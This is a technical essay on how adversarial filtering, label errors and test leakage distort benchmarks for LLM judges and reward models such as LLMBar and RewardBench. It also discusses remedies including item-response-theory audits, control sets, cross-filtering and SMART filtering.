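LLMBar's filter kept pairs that ChatGPT got wrong when it saw both responses together. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) also had judges score each response on its own, with the higher score deciding the verdict. On the adversarial pairs, separate scoring raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 (a later version of ChatGPT) from 36.1% to 52.4%, and that of GPT-4o from 85.9% to 87.8%. The progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is therefore about 50 points with side-by-side comparison and 35 with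 separate scoring.

Separate scoring isn't better in general. It lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 9.1 points on MT-Bench. The 2024 version of *The Comparative Trap* adds results for RewardBench's Chat section, where separate scoring lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 88.0% to 75.7%.

Jeong and colleagues argue that seeing two responses together draws a judge's attention to superficial differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also found that irrelevant features affect side-by-side verdicts more than separate scores. Their explanation is supported by the gain of almost 13 points that Llama-3.1-8B, which was not used in the filter, made from separate scoring. Filtering for failures in one format would also raise GPT-3.5's score when the format changes, and both effects probably contribute.

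**Leaked test items.** A newer model may have been trained on the test pairs. This could explain some later gains, since LLMBar and RewardBench are both public, labels included. It can't explain GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT, which Zeng and colleagues measured before they published the pairs. Leakage is a greater risk for reward models than for general models, because developers train reward models on preference pairs in the same format. Some of the text was public even before the benchmarks were released, in the collections that supplied the instructions.

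If developers publish their training data, anyone can search it for the test prompts. Otherwise, researchers can change the details of a pair and check whether the judge still picks the correct answer. In the cube pair, the side could become 5 and the correct answer 150. A judge that can solve the problem should do as well as before, but one that has memorized the original pair may do worse.

One experiment would separate most of these explanations. Researchers could write new pairs with LLMBar's Neighbor method after the newest model's training had ended, check the labels by hand and skip the vote. They would score ChatGPT, GPT-4 and later models on both the new and old pairs, using one prompt fixed in advance. Leakage and the filter could affect only the old pairs, so any progress on the new pairs would come from better judging.

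## Wrong and ambiguous labels among the kept pairs

When a filter model disagrees with a pair's label, the model has usually made a mistake, but sometimes the label is wrong. An adversarial filter keeps the pair in both cases, so wrong labels make up a larger share of the kept set than of the candidate pool.

Suppose a pool has 10,000 pairs and 2% of the labels are wrong. The filter model's choice differs from the label on 10% of the 9,800 correctly labelled pairs and 90% of the 200 wrongly labelled ones. Keeping only the pairs where they differ leaves 980 correct labels and 180 wrong ones, so 15.5% of the kept labels are wrong. A perfect judge would score 84.5% on this test.

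A better filter model raises the share further, because it makes fewer real mistakes and rejects more of the wrong labels. If the model prefers the truly better response with probability a, whatever the label, then

odds that a kept label is wrong = odds that a label in the pool is wrong × a / (1 − a)

The odds are the number of wrong labels divided by the number of correct ones. The filter multiplies the odds by 9 at a = 90% and by 49 at a = 98%. The last column of the table assumes that people then check the kept pairs, and find and discard 80% of the wrongly labeled ones.

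| How often the filter model prefers the better response | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share wrong | Share wrong after the human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,960 | 160 | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 980 | 180 | 15.5% | 3.5% |
| 95% | 490 | 190 | 27.9% | 7.2% |
| 98% | 196 | 196 | 50.0% | 16.7% |

ChatGPT scored 79% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, so LLMBar is probably closest to the first row. A developer who repeated the procedure today with a much stronger judge would be closer to the last row, where a check that finds most of the wrong labels still leaves one in six.

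Keeping only the pairs that several models get wrong raises the share of wrong labels further. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, each added model multiplies the odds that a kept pair is mislabeled. Starting from a pool with 2% wrong labels, filtering with four models that are each right 80% of the time would leave a kept set with 84% wrong labels. With four models that are right 55% of the time, the figure would be about 4%. Real models share mistakes, which weakens the effect, and VL-RewardBench probably avoided many wrong labels by using small filter models.

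The calculation assumes that wrong labels are independent of the filter model's preferences. If an annotator preferred a longer but worse response and the filter model also scores longer responses higher, the model agrees with the wrong label and the filter discards the pair. The wrong labels that survive come mostly from other sources, such as a mechanical rule for deciding which response is better.

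### Annotators agree less on what a strong filter keeps

Phang and colleagues measured something close to this in their study of 18 filter models. Two of their datasets, MNLI and SNLI, include five crowdworkers' individual labels for each test item. The datasets' creators accepted an item only if at least three of the five agreed, so agreement is always at least 60%.

| Test items | Agreement on MNLI | Agreement on SNLI |
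|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Kept by the weakest filter model | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| Kept by the strongest filter model | 73.2% | 73.2% |

On the full MNLI test, an average of about 4.4 of the five workers chose the official label. On the items that the strongest filter kept, the average was about 3.7, which is more than halfway to the lowest possible figure. On the items that AFLite removed in its first round, agreement was about 90% whichever model did the filtering.

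Agreement fell almost steadily as the filter models got stronger, but the number of items they kept on these two datasets did not, so a shrinking kept set doesn't explain the trend. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low-agreement items were ambiguous, mislabelled, or hard enough for careless annotators to get wrong. The figures fit the base-rate calculation but don't prove that wrong labels caused the fall in agreement.

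Ambiguous items can still be useful. Phang and colleagues cite work showing that people sometimes have good reasons to disagree about an item, and they suggest testing whether a model predicts how the answers split. This test could work for reward models, since the Bradley-Terry formula already turns their scores into the probability that one response is preferred. Pair accuracy ignores how the answers split, so a 3–2 vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

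Combining several filter models would not fix the labels, because Phang and colleagues found that filtering with each model they tested kept a disproportionate share of low-agreement items.

### An audit of seven benchmarks

If strong models' disagreement with a label suggests that the label is wrong, auditors can use it to look for errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models from 2023 to 2026, including six reward models, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench compare responses. The other three are multiple-choice tests with factual answers: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and versions of the maths tests MATH and GSM8K.

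Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same table of answers. Land and Bikel treat models as the students and count an answer as right when it matches the benchmark's label. Their test asks whether the chance of matching the label rises or falls as models get stronger, and it works as follows:

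1. Give every model an ability score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Use only the 16,300 items on which better models tend to do better, so that suspicious items don't distort the scale.
2. For each item, describe the chance that a model with ability θ matches the label by the curve c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)). Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A very weak model matches the label with probability c, and an extremely strong one with probability d.
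3. Fit the curve once with d fixed at 1, so that the strongest models always match the label, and once with d fixed at 0, so that they never do.
4. Compare the two fits. If the model answers fit the second curve better, flag the item.

With c = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0, for example, a model one standard deviation above average matches the label 94% of the time under the first curve and 6% under the second. The curve rises for a hard item with a correct label, because weak models fail and strong ones succeed, and falls for an item with a wrong label. A filter built on one model, or on several of similar strength, can't distinguish the two cases because it has no stronger models to compare with.

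The test flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could fit. Land and Bikel ranked them by how much better the falling curve fitted. Of the top 200, 95% had wrong labels, not counting subjective items, on which both answers were acceptable. Of all 874, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with only 3% of the items the test did not flag.

Much simpler rankings did nearly as well. Land and Bikel also ranked items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, and 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong labels. An adversarial filter with strong models selects items in almost the same way, but the test builder would keep them as the hardest ones. When Land and Bikel counted all the models equally, the share of wrong labels fell to 73.5%, presumably because weak models disagree with labels for many other reasons.

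The audit's reference labels come from GPT-5.4, a language model that read each item, along with arguments from up to three strong models on each side, and decided whether the item's label was correct, wrong or a matter of taste. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Land and Bikel reran the analysis without it and got almost the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models. If they all overvalue detail, for instance, the audit will mark some correct labels that favor short answers as wrong.

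To guard against this, Land and Bikel reviewed by hand every item that the test flagged strongly, apart from GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 spotted many real errors but sometimes accepted a label when it should have called the item subjective. They assumed that GPQA's labels were right because experts wrote and checked them, but the test still flagged six of its 165 questions. Weak models seem to have guessed on these, while strong ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the ranking as a list of items to review and don't recommend changing labels based on it alone.

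A similar method also worked when people judged the flagged items. Researchers at Stanford AI Lab flagged questions in nine benchmarks using other statistics on which models got which questions right. Human experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and confirmed that up to 84% were flawed. Fixing the flawed questions in GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place. Many of those flaws were faults in the automatic grading, so this result is better evidence of how much a few bad items can change rankings on a saturated test than of how common wrong labels are.

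### Where the wrong labels come from

Land and Bikel found that wrong labels most often come from using a mechanical rule instead of judging which response is better. In part of RewardBench's Chat section, the chosen response is whichever came from the model with the higher overall win rate. One prompt there asks the writer to be a climber at the top of Everest and describe the emotions and the view. The chosen response opens by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the rejected one plays the part. In a coding pair, the task was to round an average to the nearest integer. The chosen program rounds down and the rejected one rounds correctly, but the unit tests that set the label missed the bug.

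The problem is worst in RM-Bench. Its hardest chat pairs match a concise chosen response with a longer, formatted one that contains a factual error, to test whether reward models prefer style to substance. The audit flagged 32% of these pairs. In one, the prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response restates the task in one sentence and includes no code, while the rejected response is a working program. This label is clearly wrong, though it is sometimes debatable whether a short correct answer is better than a full answer with a small error.

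RM-Bench's pairs, which were not adversarially filtered, show that the way a test aimed at superficial quality is built can by itself introduce wrong labels. An adversarial filter would then keep most of them.

Benchmarks also inherit errors from the datasets they draw on. A GSM8K question says that Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the official answer is 150, and the multiple-choice version doesn't include 240 as an option. The original version of a JudgeBench problem about a hawk dropping its prey had the right answer, 209.1 metres, but another benchmark introduced an error when converting it to multiple choice. JudgeBench copied the wrong answer, so both responses in its pair are incorrect, and the one labelled better is the one that matches the error.

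The remaining errors are pairs with no single best answer. Two maths options may be the same number in different notation, or the choice between two responses may be a matter of taste. Land and Bikel note that such pairs may be acceptable in training data, where noise averages out, but are poor test items because each label is treated as correct. These pairs were more common lower in the ranking than at the top.

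### What every model got wrong

Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed the items on which every generative model gave the same answer, since fitting a curve requires some variation in the answers. On 27 of these items, all 108 generative models disagreed with the label. Land and Bikel examined each of the 27 by hand, and according to their notes, 22 have wrong labels and the other five are matters of taste.

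Under the strictest version of the "all" rule, which requires all 108 models to fail, a test builder would have kept only these 27 items, and the test would have measured how often a model repeats the benchmarks' errors. The mix depends heavily on one benchmark, since 24 of the 27 come from RM-Bench, but it is what the base-rate calculation predicts. When the filter includes strong models, they rarely all fail a correctly labelled pair, so the pairs that remain are mostly mislabelled.

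### A reward model that agrees with wrong labels

A model that judges well should usually disagree with a wrong label. Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, matched the detected wrong labels on the comparison benchmarks 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. The other reward models behaved much like the general models, so this effect isn't typical of reward models as a class. It also didn't appear on the factual multiple-choice tests.

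Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's developers trained it on about 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which may overlap with the sources of the benchmarks, so the model may have learned some of the test labels by accident. Alternatively, the developers or the people who made the training data may have tuned their work to public benchmarks, which would teach the model patterns specific to a benchmark even if it never saw the test items. The model's answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Skywork published the training data for an earlier generation of its reward models but not for V2, so Land and Bikel could not search V2's data for test items.

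A model might also share a benchmark's rule of thumb for reasons other than contamination. Land and Bikel call the result a reason to investigate, not proof.

Filtering would increase the effect of this sort of agreement on a model's score. Suppose two reward models are equally good on correctly labelled pairs, but one matches 78% of the wrong labels and the other 38%. In a pool with 2% wrong labels, the first leads by 0.8 points. In the kept set, with 15.5% wrong labels, it leads by 6.2 points, which is enough to change the order of a leaderboard.

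### Checking by hand

Test builders can address much of this problem by checking the kept pairs. Zeng and colleagues did this for LLMBar and caught the cube's wrong surface area. They then gave 80 random pairs to two co-authors who had not curated the set. The two agreed with each other on 18 of 20 ordinary pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones.

Three disagreements in 60 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 1% to 14%, or between 3 and 44 of the 319 adversarial pairs. The sample is large enough to show that these pairs are much clearer than those of MT-Bench, but too small to show whether they are more or less clear than the ordinary pairs.

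Agreement between two experts also does not reveal obviously wrong labels, because both experts choose the other response and the pair still counts as an agreement. Their agreement on 57 of 60 pairs is therefore evidence that few pairs are ambiguous, but the evidence that few are mislabelled comes from the earlier check by hand.

Land and Bikel's audit independently tests that check, because RewardBench's Chat Hard section contains LLMBar. The audit strongly flagged between 4.0% and 6.7% of the pairs in each part of LLMBar. It flagged 17.8% of the section's MT-Bench pairs (8 of the 45 in their copy), which were not selected by a filter and take their labels from GPT-4's ratings. In one of the flagged pairs, the chosen response says women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan, the reverse of the actual custom. How the creators set and checked the labels evidently mattered more here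 than whether they used a filter.

Another comparison suggests the same thing. With a looser threshold, the audit flagged 10% of Chat Hard and 10% of Focus, an unfiltered section of RewardBench 2 whose method comes from LLMBar. The two sets are only roughly comparable because Focus items have three rejected responses and the section's creators checked the method by hand, but not every item.

Some bad pairs got past both the vote and the check. In one of the Neighbor pairs, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The chosen response gives advice such as using a smooth surface and a compatible material. The rejected response, written for a similar question, suggests glue, a warmer bed, slower printing and a wider base, which solves the user's problem much better. The way the pair was constructed labeled the weaker response as correct, and judges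 that preferred the better one helped the pair survive the vote.

Few label errors remain, but they matter more as scores rise. Land and Bikel reviewed 29 flagged pairs among the 443 in their copy of Chat Hard. A model that disagreed with all 29 labels would lose 6.5 points, and the larger Skywork model from 2024 is 8.6 points short of a perfect score on the section. Some of the flagged labels may be right, and the model may match some of the wrong ones, so 6.5 points is the most it could lose to wrong labels among these pairs.

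## Ways to get a hard test with less bias

### Marking the filter models

Leaving the filter models out of the ranking takes almost no effort and removes the scores that the filter distorts most. A milder option is to keep them in the ranking but mark them. For each of its five filter families, *JMedEthicBench* lists the version that did the filtering next to the versions under evaluation, with an asterisk on any model that did both. Zeng and colleagues put their warning about ChatGPT in a figure caption, where anyone who copies only the numbers can easily miss it.

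Marking relatives of the filter models takes more judgement. The bias check in *JMedEthicBench* covers 15 models from the filter families, three other general-purpose models and six medical specialists, so marking every relative would mark most of the table. Family names are also an imperfect guide, since LLaMA-2 did about as badly as ChatGPT on LLMBar's adversarial pairs despite having no known tie to it. Test builders could instead report how much each model's errors overlap with those of the filter models on a few hundred unfiltered pairs. Readers would then know that a model with high overlap may have an unfairly low score, whoever made it.

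Dropping the filter models from the results doesn't fix comparisons among the rest. Even without ChatGPT in LLMBar's results, GPT-4's lead over LLaMA-2 is probably still too large. Dropping ChatGPT also removes the older model that people want to measure progress from. SWAG avoided this problem by filtering with throwaway classifiers. Small, old judges could filter reward model tests in the same way, though they would find fewer of the pairs that strong models get wrong. Phang and colleagues also warn against using the filter models' own scores to show how hard a filtered test is.

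### Filtering with a varied group

Filtering with several models reduces the influence of each one's quirks, but the result depends on how many of them must get a pair wrong for it to stay in the test. Suppose five models each get 80% of a pool of 1,000 pairs right. They all miss the same 50 very hard pairs, and each model's other 150 mistakes fall at random among the remaining 950. A model not used for filtering has the same accuracy and also misses the 50 hard pairs.

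| Failures needed, out of five | Pairs kept | Very hard pairs among them | Average filter model's score | Outside model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 598 | 8% | 67% | 77% |
| 2 | 221 | 23% | 43% | 65% |
| 3 | 79 | 63% | 14% | 31% |
| 4 | 53 | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| 5 | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The outside model's unearned lead is 11 points when one failure is enough to keep a pair, 22 points when two are required and 17 when three are, and it almost disappears when four are. A loose rule keeps so many pairs that each filter model is right on most of them, while a strict rule keeps only pairs that every filter model misses. A majority rule still leaves considerable bias.

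The example assumes that the five models' errors are unrelated except on the hard pairs, which wasn't true of the three LLaVA models that Li and colleagues used. Choosing models from different companies with different training data helps, but it can't remove weaknesses that the whole generation shares, such as a preference for long answers. The kept set then contains too many pairs where the longer answer is worse, and the first models without this preference will seem to improve enormously.

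Phang and colleagues expected AFLite to need much more computing with a varied group of models. For tests that use votes, the increase is modest, because each added model judges the pool only once. The labels need more attention, since pairs that several good judges get wrong are often mislabelled.

### An unfiltered control set

A control set shows how much of a score comes from the filter. LLMBar's 100 ordinary pairs partly serve as one, but they come from different sources than the adversarial pairs, so the filter isn't the only difference between the two sets. In the ordinary pairs from AlpacaFarm, for example, the same small model wrote both responses, while many adversarial pairs contain one response from a weak writer and one from a strong writer.

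A proper control set would be a random sample from the candidate pool, drawn before the vote and checked by hand the same way as the kept pairs. At VL-RewardBench's pace of 65 seconds per pair, checking 300 control pairs once would take about five and a half hours. An accuracy of 80% on 300 pairs has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is small enough to detect a large filter effect but not to rank models with similar accuracy.

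Sampling only the discarded pairs is more efficient, because the kept ones are already in the test. The score on the whole pool is then

(share of pairs kept × score on kept pairs) + (share discarded × score on a sample of discarded pairs)

The invented models F, G and H are each right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and the 200 kept pairs are the ones F got wrong. F scores 0% on the kept pairs and 100% on the discarded pairs, G scores 50% and 87.5%, and H scores 80% on both. Weighting the two scores by each group's share of the original pairs gives F 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 100% = 80%. G and H also get 80%, so the three models are tied again.

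If the builder sampled only 80 discarded pairs, they would label 280 pairs instead of 1,000, and the combined scores of G and H would have standard errors of three to four points. A leaderboard still needs the filtered score to separate the models, because the combined score brings back the saturation that the filter was meant to remove. It also needs the combined score so that readers can check whether a surprising order is an artefact. Wrong labels affect both scores and are more concentrated in the filtered set.

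### Cross-filtering

In cross-filtering, the test builder uses each model in turn as the filter and keeps the pairs it gets wrong as a set. The builder scores every model on every set, then averages each model's scores on only the sets filtered by other models. The table applies this to three invented models, A, B and C, which are right on 80%, 85% and 90% of a pool of 1,000 pairs. A and B share 90 mistakes, A and C share 50, and B and C share 45.

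| Model | Pool | Set filtered by A (200 pairs) | Set filtered by B (150 pairs) | Set filtered by C (100 pairs) | Average without its own set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 85% | 55% | 0% | 55% | 55% |
| C | 90% | 75% | 70% | 0% | 72.5% |

If the builder had published only the set filtered by C, the best model would have come last. With only the set filtered by B, B would have ranked below A. The averages in the last column put the three in the right order and spread them over 27.5 points instead of 10.

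These averages still compare models on different sets. C is never tested on the set it filtered, which is usually the hardest because C is the strongest filter model, so C's average is a little too high relative to the others. A stricter method compares two models only on sets that neither of them filtered. B and C are then compared on A's set, where C leads by 75% to 55%. With three models, this leaves one set per comparison. With the 18 models in Phang and colleagues' study, it would leave 16, or somewhat fewer after removing sets filtered by closely related models. They tested all 18 models on all 18 filtered sets, so their results already include every score the method needs, though they used the scores to measure the bias and not to produce a corrected ranking.

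For judges and reward models, filling the grid takes less computing than it may appear, because each model judges the whole pool only once and every kept set is selected from those verdicts. The human checks take more work, because annotators must look at every pair that appears in any set. In the example, that would be 295 pairs if all three models share 30 mistakes, compared with 200 for the set filtered by A alone. Adding a model to the leaderboard also adds a set, which shifts the existing averages.

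Cross-filtering removes the penalty for being the filter model, but it still penalizes models that resemble many of the others. If ten of 18 models came from one family, many of the test sets would be full of pairs that family tends to get wrong, which would put its members at a disadvantage against an unrelated model. Counting each family's sets as one would reduce this problem.

### Removing what every model gets right

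A builder can discard the items that every model gets right, instead of selecting items that models get wrong. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) does this for existing multiple-choice tests. Seven leading open models from different organisations answer every question. A question counts as easy if all seven answer correctly and each gives its answer a probability above 0.8. The method removes a random 90% of the easy questions and keeps the rest so that the test can still catch a future model that fails on them.

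It also removes questions that all seven models answer correctly when shown only the options, because this suggests that the questions leaked into the training data. It then drops half of each cluster of near-duplicates.

ARC, a test of school science questions, shrank by 68.9%, from 3,530 questions to 1,097. The rankings of 29 models before and after had a Kendall's tau of 0.951. This statistic compares every pair of models and is 1 when no pair changes order, so about ten of the 406 pairs swapped places. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, lost 43% of its questions, with a tau of 0.978.

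The best model's score on ARC fell from 93.9% to 83.0%, which leaves some room to measure improvement again. But part of the wider gap between models comes only from dividing by fewer questions. If two of the seven models are 40 mistakes apart, the same 40 mistakes make a gap of 1.1 points on the full test and 3.6 on the short one. The clear benefit is that each model has about two-thirds fewer questions to answer.

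The method can also favour models that weren't used as filters, because it removes every question that all the filter models get right, even if other models get it wrong. The published scores of 11 models allow a rough check. Six of them were filter models, and each kept 85% to 88% of its ARC mistakes. The removal of near-duplicates probably explains most of the loss. Three small models that weren't filters kept only 74%, 63% and 56% of their mistakes. One of them, Llama-3-8B, was 1.9 points behind the filter model Yi-34B on the full test but only 0.3 behind on the short one. Without this bias, the gap should have roughly tripled.

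The rule kept 84% of the questions that Llama-3-70B got wrong and 83% of those that Phi-3.5-MoE got wrong. Both are strong models that were not used for filtering, yet these shares are almost the same as for the filter models. The bias therefore mainly helps weak models, because the rule removes questions that they get wrong but strong models answer correctly. This makes the rule much safer for measuring progress, since a later, stronger model makes few such mistakes.

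Wrong labels also accumulate more slowly. The paper says that their share may rise and that an attempt to find and remove them did not work well. But the rise is limited by how much the dataset shrinks. ARC became 3.2 times smaller, so if 2% of its labels were wrong before, at most 6.4% could be wrong afterwards. Keeping only the mistakes of a model that is right 90% of the time would raise the same 2% to 15.5%.

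Nobody seems to have tried the method on preference pairs, though it would carry over easily. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a confidence of 0.8 means that the chosen response scores about 1.4 points higher than the rejected one. For an LLM judge, the equivalent could be picking the better response whichever order the two appear in. Reward models often agree on a pair because the better response is also the longer one. Removing all such pairs would leave a test that favors models biased against long answers, so the random 10% would matter more here than it does on ARC.

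### Weighting items by how well they separate models

Item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels, can also decide how much each item should count. Each item's curve has the same four numbers here: difficulty b, steepness a, lowest chance c and highest chance d. Writing P for the chance of a right answer, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, measure an item's value for a model of ability θ by its Fisher information:

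I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)² × P(1 − P))

The higher this number, the more precisely the item measures a model's ability. For example, a test pair with two responses has c = 0.5. With d = 1, a = 2 and b = 0, a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty has a P of 75%, and the information is 0.33. For a model two standard deviations stronger, P is 99% and the information falls to 0.035. For a model two standard deviations weaker, the information is only 0.001, because that model is guessing and a correct guess can't be distinguished from a correct answer based on knowledge.

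A builder can keep the items that are most informative at the abilities that matter, or keep all the items and weight them when estimating ability. Either way, no single model's mistakes decide what counts as hard. Items on which strong and weak models do equally well, including many ambiguous pairs, get almost no weight. Wrongly labelled items stand out because stronger models are less likely to get them right.

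Zhou and colleagues estimated the four numbers for 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks, using neural networks and the answers of 12 models. Rankings based on their selected items agreed better with human preferences. They found that few items had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. HellaSwag, which had been very hard for the model used to filter it, was among the easier tests. However, twelve right-or-wrong answers per item are little evidence for estimating four numbers, and weighting can't make a test harder than its hardest items.

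Using more models makes the estimates more reliable. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Keeping the most informative 10% of the questions, with a mix of difficulties, gave nearly the same results as the full set on which models were stronger. However, Ai2 selected and tested the questions on the same benchmarks that the method had learned from, and none of the models is newer than March 2025. Ai2 also reports that a plain average predicts models' ranking on held-out items slightly better than its own method.

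The project estimates more than one ability at a time. It found that scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, were much more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. Reward model tests could have the same problem, since a pair from LLMBar may require knowledge, careful reading and the ability to look past polished writing, and a single ability score would combine all three.

Item weights also depend on which models supply the answers. If most of the models come from two families, the habits those families share look like ability. An item that a generally weak model gets right and strong models get wrong receives a low weight, which is reasonable if the label is wrong but unfair if the weak model has a rare skill. Estimating the weights without the model under test, as cross-filtering does when it builds its sets, would remove the most direct dependence. Ai2 also mentions the risk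 that someone could use the estimates to delete the most informative safety questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass.

### Difficulty without selecting failures

A test builder can also make the task itself harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) started from about 3,000 prompts and ended with 1,865. About 70% are unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot, and the researchers checked them for overlap with twenty common tests. New prompts protect against leaks and tuning to old tests, which could otherwise look like progress.

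Most items in RewardBench 2 have one correct response and three incorrect ones. If a model won each comparison 90% of the time and the comparisons were independent, it would win all three only 73% of the time. For equally steep items whose difficulty matches the model's ability, the Fisher information is 0.6 when chance is 25% and 0.33 when chance is 50%. Four responses therefore give nearly twice the information of two, without anyone having to select items that a model got wrong, though they take more work to write and check. Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

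For their Factuality section, they also collected both ordinary responses that happened to contain errors and responses from models told to insert subtle errors. Reward models found the ordinary errors harder to spot. Deliberately misleading responses may contain patterns that a reward model can learn, as machine-written endings did in SWAG.

Focus, the largest section with 495 items, uses LLMBar's method of answering slightly altered prompts but doesn't filter items for difficulty. The leading models in the published results score between 80.5% and 98.4% on this section. These scores are consistent with LLMBar being hard only because of its filter, but they don't prove it.

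The comparison can't support that conclusion. Most of the models with high Focus scores are newer than the judges that struggled with LLMBar in 2023. LLMBar's Neighbor pairs also deliberately make the wrong response the better-written one, while Focus draws its responses from a common pool of eight models. Focus has four responses per item instead of two, and this format makes it harder. A model that picks the right one must beat each rejected response, so its accuracy on pairs would be at least as high as its Focus score. The format therefore can't explain why Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 scored higher on Focus (96.2%) than on Chat Hard (88.4%).

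Training data also matters a good deal. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same base. The one trained on a general preference mixture scored 71.3% on Focus, and the one trained on Skywork's mixture scored 93.7%. They note that Skywork assembled its mixture to do very well on existing benchmarks, one of which includes LLMBar. Some of the high Focus scores may therefore reflect practice on LLMBar's type of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, had the lowest Focus score of the group and the highest Math score.

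Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 responses on other tests. Scores on its Focus section correlated less strongly, perhaps because none of those tests measures the same skill. The average scores predicted training results less well. A reward model built on Llama scored 72.9, but the chatbot trained with it did worse than one trained with a reward model that scored 67.9 and had the same origins as the chatbot.

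### Does the Math section contain a filter?

For the Math section, eight models each answered every prompt five times. The most common answer became the reference, a small model graded the responses against it, and people checked every finished item. A prompt entered the test only if its 40 responses included at least one right answer and three wrong ones.

This rule is a filter because it removes prompts that the eight models nearly always solve. If each response is independently right 80% of the time, about 99% of prompts qualify. At 95%, about a third do, and at 99%, fewer than one in a hundred. A single weak model can be enough for a prompt to qualify. If seven models always solve a prompt and the eighth fails half the time, the prompt has a 50% chance of qualifying.

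Unlike LLMBar's rule, this one selects prompts that models answer wrongly, and a judge can often recognise a wrong answer to a problem that it would sometimes fail itself. Solving and judging are related abilities, though, and a judge that makes the same algebra mistake as the generator may prefer the wrong response. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, which could pull a Llama-based reward model towards Llama's answers, whether wrong or right.

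The results show no obvious penalty. Three of the eight generators are Qwen models, yet the best reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 71.6% on Math, against 66.7% for the best built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Malik and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's strength in maths, which could also hide a small penalty. Grouping the items by which model wrote the wrong answers, and scoring each family of reward models separately, would help to show whether there is one.

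The Factuality filter works in the opposite direction, keeping items on which two models agreed. GPT-4o labelled the responses as accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. This should favour both models as judges, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% on the finished section. The test asks judges to pick the better response overall or rate each one, instead of picking the most accurate, and this change probably lowered its score more than the filter raised it.
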